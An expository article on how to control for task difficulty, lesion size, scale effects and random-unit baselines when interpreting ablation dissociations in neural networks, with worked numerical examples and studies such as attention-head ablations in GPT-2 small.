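# Controls for task difficulty and lesion size in neural network ablation comparisons

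## What an ablation comparison shows and what can mislead it

In an ablation comparison, researchers disable a chosen set of a trained neural network's parts, run the damaged network on two or more tasks, and compare how far performance falls on each. If disabling one set ruins the network's arithmetic but not its grammar, and disabling another set does the reverse, the network may handle arithmetic and grammar with separate parts. Neurologists have long drawn similar conclusions from brain injuries. But this pattern may also arise because one task was harder, one set was larger, or the numbers researchers substituted for the disabled parts did damage of their own.

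### Units, ablation and deficits

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights and passes the results on. Training sets the weights. The numbers that flow through the network for a given input are called activations.

A *unit* is whatever part of this calculation the researcher disables. It can be a single neuron, which carries one activation, or a filter in an image network, which responds to one visual pattern wherever it appears. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, the unit is often an attention head, which moves information between word positions, or an MLP block, a bank of neurons that processes each position separately. Some studies disable a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons.

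These choices differ greatly in scale. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted the units of their language models in two ways. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 units when they counted heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted the neurons inside the MLP blocks. Two papers that each report the effect of removing "one unit" can differ by a factor of thousands in the amount removed.

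*Ablation*, or lesioning, means overwriting the activations or weights of chosen units in a trained network and measuring performance again without retraining. (Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" for training a new system with one design feature left out.) Retraining would mask the effect of the ablation, because networks recover quickly. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed up to 80% of the filters in a layer of an image classifier, and a single round of further training restored most of the lost accuracy.

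The same researchers also damaged a much smaller network that read handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They silenced the 20 neurons of its first hidden layer one at a time by setting all of a neuron's incoming weights to zero. Silencing neuron 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while silencing neuron 6 lowered it by 1.4. Each of these figures is a *deficit*, the performance of the intact network minus that of the ablated one on the same task. An overall deficit can hide large differences between digits. Without neuron 12, the network lost more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 and fewer than 10 on four others, while silencing neuron 19 mainly affected the digit 1. Deficits can also be negative. Silencing neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved the recognition of fives by 5.7.

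How large a deficit looks depends on the metric. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested language models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In one model, ablating five attention heads that attend to the repeated name barely changed accuracy, which rose by 0.6 points. But the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Accuracy falls only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, so anyone who measured accuracy alone would have concluded that those heads didn't matter for the task.

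### Single and double dissociation

A *dissociation* is an ablation that harms one task clearly more than another. A *double dissociation* is a pair of ablations, one that mainly harms task A and one that mainly harms task B.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, for a reason that still applies. Davies reconstructs his argument in *Double Dissociation*. Suppose patients with damaged temporal lobes struggle to tell things apart by sight but can still do so by touch. Teuber thought this was not enough to show that the region is specialised for vision, since visual discrimination might merely be the more vulnerable of two abilities that both depend on the temporal lobes. He had in mind Karl Lashley's 1930 report that a rat's mastery of a complex maze suffered from the loss of any part of the cortex, provided the loss exceeded 15%, whereas mastery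 of a simpler maze survived losses of up to 50%. On those figures, a rat that loses 30% of its cortex, from anywhere, will fail the complex maze and run the simple one. This dissociation does not show where in the brain either skill resides.

Teuber therefore asked for a second lesion, in a different place, with the reverse effect. In the encyclopedia entry *Double Dissociation*, Caplan (2018) gives the familiar clinical example in admittedly simplified form. Damage to Broca's area impairs language production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs language comprehension. Teuber called such a pattern "what is needed for conclusive proof" of specificity. Later writers kept the method but stopped calling its evidence conclusive. Davies treats a double dissociation as ordinary evidence, which favours the theory that best explains it but does not entail any theory.

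Neuropsychologists face limits that network researchers do not. *Methods matter*, by Bell and Bultitude, lists some of them: nobody controls where a patient's lesion falls or how large it is, strokes follow blood vessels rather than functional boundaries, and doctors may test a patient only weeks or years after the injury, when the brain may have reorganised. A network researcher can choose the size and location of a lesion, then restore the network moments later and try another. Controls that clinicians lack are therefore easy to run on networks, which makes it harder to excuse a paper that leaves them out.

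Many network experiments find only a single dissociation. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) describes a network that repeats real and invented words. The researchers ablated its hidden units one at a time, looking for some that served real words and others that served invented ones, as a standard two-route theory of human speech predicts. Every ablation caused somewhat more errors on invented words than on real ones. The same result would appear if invented words were simply harder for a damaged network to repeat.

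### A worked example

This example has two tasks, A and B, and two sets of *target units*, the units that a study selects as important for a task and then ablates. Set A is selected for task A and set B for task B. The deficits below are invented and are given in percentage points.

| | Deficit on task A | Deficit on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate set A | 30 | 5 |
| Ablate set B | 4 | 25 |
| Ablate random units | 3 | 3 |

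Set A harms task A by 25 points more than it harms task B. Set B harms task B by 21 points more than it harms task A. The sum of the two differences is the *interaction*:

(30 − 5) + (25 − 4) = 46

An interaction of zero would mean that the gap between the tasks was the same whichever set the researchers removed. A constant extra deficit tied to one task or one set cancels out of the interaction. If task A lost 10 extra points under any ablation, the four deficits would be 40, 5, 14 and 25, and the interaction would still be (40 − 5) + (25 − 14) = 46. It would also be 46 if set A were so large that removing it lowered both scores by 10 extra points.

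Damage is rarely additive. Suppose instead that both tasks use all of one common pool of units, and that set B is a smaller set from that pool with a fifth of set A's effect. Ablating set A lowers performance by 30 on task A and 5 on task B, as before, while ablating set B lowers it by 6 and 1. The interaction is (30 − 5) + (1 − 6) = 20, which is positive even though the network has no division of labour. The second bracket is negative because ablating set B harms task A more than task B, the task it is supposed to serve. A double dissociation requires both brackets to be positive, so reporting only their sum is not enough.

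One can also read the table down its columns. On task A, ablating set A does 26 points more damage than ablating set B (30 − 4); on task B, ablating set B does 20 points more than ablating set A (25 − 5). These differences total 46, as the row differences do. However, reading along a row holds the lesion fixed and changes the task, so differences in task difficulty can affect the result, whereas reading down a column holds the task fixed and changes the lesion, so differences in lesion size can affect it. Li and Subramani use the column version and call it the *specificity gap*, which is the deficit on a task from ablating its own units minus the mean deficit on that task from ablating other tasks' units. With only two tasks, the gaps are 26 and 20 points.

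The bottom row is a *random-unit baseline*, the deficit from ablating units chosen at random. Compared with this baseline, ablating set A does 27 points of extra damage on task A and 2 on task B, while ablating set B does 22 on task B and 1 on task A. So most of the harm each set does to the other task would have occurred with any ablation. If the baseline on task A were 28 instead of 3, the interaction would stay the same, because it is calculated without the baseline. But set A's 30-point deficit on task A would be unremarkable, and the result to explain would be set B's deficit of only 4 points.

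### Three rival explanations

Teuber worried that unequal task difficulty could explain a dissociation. Davies borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer two reading systems from this, only that rare words demand more of one system. Shallice calls this kind of dissociation a *resource artefact*.

Unequal lesion size can also mislead the comparison. Set A may contain more units than set B, or units that carry more of the network's activity. Li and Subramani expect removing any set of components to cause some loss of performance, whether or not those components are relevant to the task.

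The *replacement value*, which the researcher substitutes for an ablated activation, can itself lower performance. Researchers often use zero, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that activations are seldom zero, so a drop in performance may come from feeding later layers abnormal values rather than from losing what the unit contributed.

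### Three claims of increasing strength

Papers that report ablations tend not to distinguish three claims, each of which needs its own comparison: that the units matter for a task, that they matter more than arbitrary units do, and that they matter more for this task than for others.

Comparing the ablated network with the intact one is enough to show that units matter for a task. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, if a model can no longer name a country's capital once a neuron is set to zero, the neuron played some part in recalling capitals. This standard is low enough that even the random units in the worked example meet it, since ablating them lowers performance by 3 points.

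The claim that the target units matter more than arbitrary ones needs a random-unit baseline. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran this comparison on seven language models and 67 points of English grammar. For each point, they took 500 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most between the two. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on 500 new pairs, so that the result could not depend on quirks of the sentences used for selection. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they ablated a random 1% of units. The drop from ablating the selected units ranged from 0.76% in the DeepSeek model to 20.91% in Gemma, so the claim is much safer for some models than for others.

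A baseline can also reverse the ranking of two results. Xu ablated five selected heads in the model OLMo 1B, and accuracy at continuing sequences, such as days of the week or months, fell by 81 points. In another model, Pythia 1B, ablating five heads selected for a different task, finishing a date range with a later year, caused a drop of 69 points. Ablating random heads from the same layers caused an average drop of 57.5 points over ten draws in OLMo and no drop in Pythia, so the Pythia result is stronger relative to its baseline.

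Neither comparison tests whether the units serve *this* task in particular. To test that, researchers have to ablate the same units and measure other tasks too. Preferably, they also ablate the other tasks' units, which fills in the whole table. Hanna and colleagues criticize an earlier study for skipping this check. The study identified parameters whose removal harmed a model across many languages and called them a core linguistic region, without checking whether the removal harmed anything besides language. Removing parameters that every ability depends on would also have harmed the model across many languages.

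Li and Subramani's results show that this can happen. They selected heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, and on most of the tasks the selected units did more damage than random sets of the same size and composition. Yet ablating the units selected for another task did nearly as much damage as ablating a task's own, with a specificity gap of only 0.7 points under one selection method and 5.4 under another. The selections overlapped heavily. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were selected for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. When the researchers selected individual neurons instead, using the same models and tasks, the gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. The neuron results therefore support the strongest claim, while the results for heads and MLP blocks support little more than the middle one.

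It helps to write down each claim separately before running any experiments. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) does this for units selected for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. It predicts that ablating these units will lower scores on theory-of-mind tasks, and will lower them more than ablating a control set of the least active units. It makes the same two predictions for pragmatics, the grasp of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, and also predicts that performance on basic language tests will be spared. Any of these predictions can fail while the others hold, and stating them separately lets the reader see which ones failed.

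Even if the strongest claim holds in both directions and by a wide margin, it does not show that the two tasks run on separate machinery, which is the conclusion people usually want. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts and another with the reverse allergy. The two foods share nearly all of the digestive tract and differ in some small chemical step, but damage at that step can produce a double dissociation as extreme as one likes. An investigator who knew nothing of anatomy might therefore infer that one system digests prawns and another digests peanuts.

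Every dissociation also includes a task that the lesion did not impair, and that task may have been spared because another part of the network took over. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned every neuron and connection of a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 by itself had little effect on the score, but when they averaged its effect over many combinations of simultaneous lesions, it was the most influential neuron in the network. Cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more harm than cutting any other single connection, even though removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost no harm.

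Fakhar and Hilgetag also describe an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who simulated a microprocessor and disabled its transistors one at a time to see which video games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each of these performs a simple operation that only that game happened to need, and is not dedicated to the game itself.

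## Task difficulty, floors and ceilings

Shallice's reader, who can read common words but not rare ones, shows a single dissociation. Unequal task difficulty can also produce an apparent double dissociation, even when both tasks use every unit in the same pool.

### One pool of units, two tasks

Suppose that damage to a network reduces some resource, such as the number of working units in a shared pool. A task's *performance-resource curve* plots the network's score on that task against the amount of the resource that remains. Davies, following Shallice's 1988 book, assumes only that the score never improves as the resource shrinks. So one task's score may fall steadily while another's stays flat and then drops, even though both tasks use the same units. A dissociation is a resource artefact when such differences between curves are enough to explain it.

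Pruning a language model can harm its performance on some tasks much more than on others. Engineers prune a model by setting its less important weights to zero, which reduces the computation needed to run it. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) compares pruned models on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and on GSM8K, where it writes out solutions to school mathematics problems. As pruning became more aggressive, HellaSwag scores declined only mildly, while GSM8K scores fell sharply. Models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3 families both showed this pattern.

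The paper's explanation is that generating text tolerates less damage than choosing among given options, and simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a written solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole solution is right about 61% of the time. If accuracy per step falls to 97%, that figure drops to 22%. A task with only one such step would lose just 2 percentage points from the same damage, so a larger drop on written solutions can be explained without assuming that the pruning damaged units specialized for mathematics.

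In this invented example, tasks A and B both use every unit in the same pool. Researchers ablate 20% of the pool in one copy of the network and 60% in another.

| | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% lesion | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60% lesion | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Task A's score falls in proportion to the damage. Task B can tolerate some damage, so its score is unchanged by the small lesion but falls sharply under the large one. The small lesion therefore harms A more than B (by 0.2), and the large lesion harms B more than A (by 0.3). This pattern has the form of a double dissociation. It also meets the requirement that both brackets of the interaction be positive, with (0.2 − 0) + (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.5.

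In both columns, the large lesion leaves the lower score, 0.4 against 0.8 on task A and 0.1 against 1.0 on task B, as we would expect from two amounts of the same damage. If we treat the small lesion as task A's own and the large one as task B's, the specificity gaps are −0.4 and 0.9. Their average of 0.25 is large enough to look like specificity, so a paper that reports only an average gap can also miss the artefact.

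Neuropsychologists have tried to tighten the definition by requiring each patient to score within the normal range on their better task. Davies points out that this isn't enough. If the cut-off is 0.90, patients who score 0.89 and 0.91 on task A fall on opposite sides of it, though the difference may be noise.

### Why a crossover between lesions is stronger evidence

Researchers can control for task difficulty by comparing lesions within each task and checking whether their order of severity reverses from one task to the other. A single resource shared by both tasks cannot produce that reversal.

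The proof is short. Let r₁ and r₂ be the amounts of resource that lesions 1 and 2 leave, and let f_A(r) and f_B(r) be the scores on the two tasks, neither of which ever falls as r grows. Suppose lesion 1 leaves the higher score on task A:

f_A(r₁) > f_A(r₂)

Then r₁ must be greater than r₂, because with an equal or smaller amount of resource the score on A could not be higher. But if r₁ > r₂, then

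f_B(r₁) ≥ f_B(r₂)

so lesion 1 cannot leave the lower score on task B. If researchers do find that lesion 1 leaves the higher score on A and the lower score on B, a single resource of this kind is ruled out, whatever the shapes of the two curves.

The original worked example passes this test because ablating set A impairs task A more than ablating set B does, and impairs task B less. A difference in lesion size could explain one of these results but not both.

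The proof holds only if both differences between lesions are larger than chance variation would produce and damage never improves performance. The second condition sometimes fails in networks. For example, silencing a neuron made Meyes and colleagues' digit classifier better at recognizing fives.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociation. If one process helps task A and hinders task B, weakening it by different amounts would produce a crossover. Their stricter test is a *reversed association*, a non-monotonic relation in which the two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij describe this pattern as sufficient to infer at least two processes.

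A reversed association requires at least three conditions, which the intact network and the two lesioned networks provide. Suppose the intact network scores 90 on both tasks. With the deficits from the worked example, it scores 60 on A and 85 on B without set A, and 86 on A and 65 on B without set B. Both scores rise from either lesion to the intact network, but from the first lesion to the second, the score on A rises while the score on B falls. A single quantity could not produce both patterns if increasing it always helped or always harmed each task.

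*State-trace analysis* extends the same idea to many conditions. Researchers plot the score on one task against the score on the other, one point per condition, and check whether all the points could lie on one steadily rising or falling curve. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied it to nine papers on reasoning and 28 on how people learn categories, all of which other psychologists had cited as evidence for two mental systems. Many of the dissociations in reasoning and most of those in category learning disappeared. Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, replied that the result was "preordained" and was no evidence for or against multiple systems. This objection has some merit, because two separate systems can also produce points along one curve if every condition strengthens or weakens both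 together.

Points that do not fit one curve are not decisive evidence of a second system either. In *State-trace analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) simulated a simple recurrent network, which feeds its own previous state back in as input, and obtained several curves by changing only its learning rate, a change few people would count as a second system.

A crossover rules out a single resource but doesn't establish two separate mechanisms. Davies describes a system in which two modules both contribute to both tasks. If task A depends more on one module and task B on the other, partial damage to each module produces a crossover. Chater gives the example of a javelin thrower and a shot-putter with blisters on different parts of the hand. Each can still manage the other's event, though both events use nearly the whole body.

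Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, got a crossover from a network with even less division of labour. He trained it on 200 items that followed a rule and 20 exceptions, and presented the exceptions about 30 times as often. Light damage mainly impaired performance on the rule-following items, while heavy damage mainly impaired performance on the exceptions. This happened whether he removed hidden units or connections, but at different rates, so he could produce a crossover by choosing suitable amounts of each. The result required a careful balance of item frequencies and two kinds of damage. The lesson for ablation studies is to damage both sets of target units in the same way, because a crossover between zeroed attention heads and deleted weights is weaker evidence than one between two sets of zeroed heads.

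### Ways to match difficulty

Many studies cannot report a crossover, because they ablate only one set of target units or because ablating one set impairs both tasks more than ablating the other does. Researchers then have to argue that the two tasks were equally vulnerable to ablation.

The easiest way to control for task difficulty is to pick tasks on which the intact network is equally accurate. Tasks matched this way can still differ in fragility, as in the example with one pool of units, where the network scored 1.0 on both tasks before any damage. Bullinaria's simulations show why. Accuracy measures how many items clear a threshold, but not by how much. Each output unit in his networks adds up its inputs, and an output that should be on counts as correct if the sum exceeds 2.2. Items with sums of 3 and 12 are therefore both correct, but if damage halves every sum, the first falls to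 1.5 and fails, while the second falls to 6 and still passes. In the simulations, the network learned frequent items and items that followed a rule first. These items finished training furthest from the threshold and were the last to fail when he removed connections.

Tasks also differ in the score a network would get by guessing. A network that is right 80% of the time is 30 points above chance on two-option questions and 55 points above chance on four-option questions, so an ablation that reduced it to guessing would lower its score by 30 points on one task and 55 on the other. Matching tasks on their margin above chance removes this bias. It does not solve Bullinaria's problem, because when two tasks have equal margins, the items in one can still be much closer to failure than the items in the other.

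A third approach is to make easier and harder versions of a single task. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) tested Vicuna-7B, an open language model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering more than 50 subjects. They varied the number of answer options from two to four and the number of solved examples in the prompt from none to five, then deleted the model's smallest weights. Performance fell more on the harder versions at the same level of pruning. The researchers could delete up to 14% of the weights without any loss when the prompt had five solved examples, but not when it had none.

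The comparison by number of options is weaker evidence that difficulty itself matters than the comparison by number of solved examples, because the number of options changes the guessing rate and the number of examples does not. Yin and colleagues measured proportional loss, the change in score divided by the intact score, without subtracting chance. A model that starts at 60% and is damaged until it can only guess would therefore lose a sixth of its score with two options but more than half with four.

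Versions of each task at different difficulty levels can serve as a control for a dissociation. Suppose ablating the target units harms task A more than task B. Difficulty is a good explanation if a harder version of B loses as much performance as A, and a poor one if the easiest version of A still loses more than the hardest version of B. The versions need to differ in little besides difficulty. If one version includes five solved examples in the prompt, for instance, the model may answer partly by imitating them, which is a different computation and could rely on different units.

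Yin and colleagues also tried quantization, which stores every weight at lower precision instead of deleting some. Quantization did not produce the same orderly relation between difficulty and loss. Fragility evidently depends on both the task and the kind of damage, so tasks that match under pruning may not match under another intervention.

Researchers can also match individual items. Bullinaria discusses a network by Marchman that turned English verb stems into past tenses, in which regular verbs seemed more vulnerable to damage than irregular ones. Marchman had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. When Bullinaria trained a network with a frequency ratio of 20, the frequent exceptions likewise survived damage better than the rare regular items, although regular items survived better when frequencies were equal. By changing the ratio, he could obtain a dissociation in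 either direction. Avoiding this problem requires comparing regular and irregular items matched for frequency and any other property that affects learning. This is hard with real language, because rare irregular verbs tend to become regular or drop out of use.

A more direct method than predicting a task's fragility from something else is to measure it, by ablating random units and dividing each task's deficit under the target ablation by its mean deficit under the random ablations. Suppose ablating the target units lowers the score on task A by 24 points and on task B by 6, while ablating random units lowers them by 12 and 3. The target ablation does twice the damage of the random ones on both tasks, so the larger drop on task A is not evidence of a dissociation. The method depends on a well-designed random baseline, and it fails when random ablations barely affect a task, because dividing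 by a number near zero makes even a small deficit look enormous.

Researchers can also match the lesions instead of the tasks. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) tests how well language models predict recordings of brain activity after some of their parameters are removed. Removing a core set of parameters made these predictions worse, but it also made the models drastically worse at predicting text, so the brain result may partly reflect a general collapse. A random ablation made this explanation less likely but did not rule it out. The paper recommends also testing lesions that remove different parameters but damage language modelling by the same amount overall. If both lesions worsen brain prediction equally, the core parameters had no special role in it.

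### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

Comparing deficits across tasks assumes that losing a point means the same thing on each task. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why psychologists should not assume this. He imagined a memory experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Their chance of answering correctly falls further in the second condition, but this does not show that they forget faster in it. The probability of a correct answer only reflects the quality of the information in memory, and nobody knows the exact relation between the two. Loftus drew four possible relations, in all of which better information means more correct answers, and applied each to the same data. Forgetting was faster in the second condition under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under another, and slower in the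 second condition under the last.

The same thing can happen to a dissociation. In this invented example, the scores are the probabilities a network assigns to the right answer before and after the same ablation.

| | Before | After | Loss in points | Proportional loss | Loss in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 40 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Task B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20 | 50% | 0.69 |
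| Task C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 20 | 67% | 1.10 |

The last column uses natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. A loss of 0.69 nats means the probability has halved. In points, task A loses twice as much as task B. As a proportion or in nats, the two lose the same amount, so the interaction disappears, and the order of tasks A and C reverses. Which scale is right depends on how damage to a unit translates into a lower score, which the researchers usually don't know.

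Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction *removable* if some order-preserving transformation of the scores makes it vanish. Only crossover interactions are nonremovable. They could classify only four of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in a year's issues of *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable. They also gave 100 psychology students and academics a questionnaire containing a removable interaction, and four recognised it as removable.

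An ablation study has to choose its crossover carefully, because Loftus's rule assumes that one curve links the hidden quantity to all four scores, and two tasks may have different curves. That is how the single pool of units could reverse the order of the tasks between the 20% and the 60% lesion. Comparing lesions within each task avoids this problem. Stretching task A's scale cannot change which lesion left the higher score on A, and the same is true of task B, even if its scale needs a different stretch. If one lesion leaves the higher score on A and the other leaves the higher score on B, that crossover rules out a single resource and does not depend on the choice of scale.

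Matching the tasks' intact scores also makes their losses easier to compare. If two tasks start at 0.9 and an ablation lowers one to 0.5 and the other to 0.7, the first has lost more on any scale that treats the tasks alike. If they start far apart, which task lost more can depend on the scale.

A floor or a ceiling is a flat stretch at the end of the curve. At the ceiling, an ablation can remove much of what a task depends on before any answer changes, and at the floor, the model has no correct answers left to lose. In both cases the deficit is near zero, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the units do not matter for the task. For example, removing Xu's heads for repeated names shrank the model's margin but barely changed its accuracy.

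Wagenmakers and colleagues treat floors and ceilings as symptoms of the wider scale problem. They also identify a borderline class of interactions in which one of the effects is zero. Strictly, no transformation can remove such an interaction, because a zero effect stays zero. But a test that finds no significant effect has not shown that the effect is zero, especially when performance is at chance or at its maximum and small changes are hard to detect. Many network dissociations take this form, where lesioning the target units harms one task and appears to spare another. Interpreting them therefore requires knowing how much room the spared task had to fall. Floors and ceilings cannot create a false crossover between lesions, because a curve with a flat stretch may still never fall, but they can hide a real one.

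### Copying and arithmetic in GPT-2

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined these problems in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads in 12 layers. In the copying task, the model read four unrelated words, then the first three again, and had to continue with the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20. On 200 examples of each, the intact model scored 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on arithmetic.

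Accuracy could not have given a fair comparison because it was near its ceiling for copying and at its floor for arithmetic. Removing any heads that mattered enough for copying would have seemed to spare arithmetic, whose accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which could still fall for both tasks. It averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. The model almost always copied correctly even though it typically gave the right word less than an even chance, which accuracy alone would not show.

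Before measuring any deficits, Huang had to make sure that the code ablated the intended heads. Researchers usually ablate a head with a *hook*, code that intercepts activations as the model runs. In GPT-2, each attention block places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, then multiplies them by a weight matrix that mixes them. To remove head 3, the hook must zero the third slice before this mixing. An easy mistake is to zero the third slice of the block's output instead, where every slice contains contributions from all 12 heads. Huang found this mistake in existing code.

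Across the 144 heads, the two versions' effects on copying had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A researcher using the faulty hook would still get a ranking and a set of deficits, and could not tell from them that there was a mistake.

With the correct hook, Huang removed the heads one at a time and selected the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word on half of the copying examples. On the other half, removing one of these five reduced it by 0.412 nats on average, which lowers the word's probability by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew random sets of five heads and averaged their separate effects in the same way. The average reduction per head was 0.029 nats for sets from the whole model and 0.051 for sets from the same layers as the selected heads. None of 1,000 draws of either kind matched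 the selected heads. This is solid evidence that these heads matter more for copying than arbitrary heads do.

The results did not support the claim that the selected heads matter specifically for copying. Huang found that removing one of them produced an average deficit 0.139 nats larger on copying than on arithmetic. The arithmetic deficit was therefore about 0.273 nats, two-thirds of the copying deficit, although arithmetic accuracy could not have registered any loss. For random heads, the difference between the tasks averaged 0.011 nats, but it varied so much from draw to draw that the result for the selected heads was not significant (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to reporting whatever it found. Removing the selected heads still damaged copying far more than removing random ones, but the difference between the tasks shrank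 to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

The same procedure produced a different result in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads. All deficits in the table are in nats, averaged over heads removed one at a time.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correlation between faulty and correct hooks | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Top-five heads in common | 0 | 0 |
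| Copying deficit, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying deficit, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Copying deficit, random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying minus arithmetic deficit, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus arithmetic deficit, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In DistilGPT2, removing a selected head produced an average arithmetic deficit of only about 0.094 nats, and the specificity test passed easily. Dividing by the random deficits gives the same verdicts. By subtraction, the average random deficit on arithmetic is about 0.018 nats in GPT-2 small and 0.057 in DistilGPT2. In GPT-2 small, the selected heads then did roughly 14 times the damage of random heads on copying and 15 times on arithmetic, so the apparent preference for copying disappears. In DistilGPT2, the ratios are about 7 for copying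 and 1.6 for arithmetic. The ratios are rough because the random deficits are so small, but the contrast between the models is too large to come from rounding.

Even the DistilGPT2 result is a single dissociation. Huang selected no heads for arithmetic, so there is no second lesion to test for a crossover. Adding one would be hard with this pair of tasks, because a model that never gets a sum right may have no arithmetic mechanism to damage. Any drop in its log-probability on sums could reflect only the loss of general patterns in which numbers tend to follow an equals sign.

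## Random-unit and size-matched baselines

The ratios that compared copying with arithmetic in GPT-2 are only as reliable as the random ablations they are based on, and so is any claim that a study's target units matter more than arbitrary units. Researchers have to choose how many random sets to ablate and in what ways those sets should resemble the target set. Either choice can determine whether a deficit looks unusual.

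### The procedure

1. Split the task's examples in two and select the target units using one part only.
2. Draw B random sets of units, each the same size as the target set and containing none of its units.
3. Ablate each random set in the same way as the target set, with the same code and the same replacement value.
4. Measure every deficit on the examples that played no part in the selection.
5. Count the random sets that do at least as much damage as the target set. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

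The split between selection and evaluation examples matters because sampling noise affects which units are selected. Suppose a model has 144 heads, none of which matters for the task, and noise gives each head a measured deficit that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The five heads with the largest measured deficits will average about 2 points on the examples used to select them, but about zero on fresh examples. Random sets are not chosen for their measured deficits, so a comparison on the selection examples would favour the target units even if they were irrelevant to the task.

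The formula in step 5 follows from ranking the target set and the B random sets by damage. If the selection method were no better than chance, the target set would be one more random draw, equally likely to have any of the B + 1 ranks. Its chance of ranking in the top k + 1 would then be (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 99 random sets, two of which match or exceed the target's damage, p is 3/100.

Some software reports k/B instead of (k + 1)/(B + 1), which gives a p-value of zero whenever no random set matches the target. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, point out that k/B understates the p-value by about 1/B. They worry most about studies that run many tests, because a simple correction that multiplies each p-value by the number of tests leaves a p-value of zero unchanged.

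A less obvious problem with step 2 is that it leaves out every set that shares even one unit with the target set. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) works out when the formula is exact, and its conditions let researchers leave the original arrangement, here the target set itself, out of the draws. Step 2 goes further by also leaving out the overlapping sets. This hardly matters when the targets are 1% of a large pool, but it can matter a great deal in a small one.

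Suppose a layer has 16 heads, and removing one particular head ruins performance on the task while removing any other does nothing. Five heads picked blindly will include the critical head 31% of the time (5/16). When they do, random sets drawn only from the other 11 heads can't contain it, so the blind pick does more damage than every random set and p is as small as B allows. Drawing the random sets from all 16 heads fixes this, because about 31% of them would also contain the critical head and p would be near 0.31.

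### Why a handful of draws is not enough

Even if the target set does more damage than every random set, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1).

| Random sets | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 19 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 320 | 0.0031 |
| 500 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 |

Testing several tasks requires more draws. The Holm correction compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) applies it to 16 sets of neurons, each selected for a different concept, so the smallest p-value has to be 0.05/16 or less. That takes at least 319 random sets per concept, and the study used 320. Two of the 16 target sets did more damage than every random set early in training, and eight did by the end, and all of these passed the correction. With 300 random sets, none could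 have passed, however large their effects. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which ablates directions in activation space, needed fewer draws because it had only eight main tests. It drew 500 random directions from the same layer for each test, and the corrected p-values were all 0.02 or lower.

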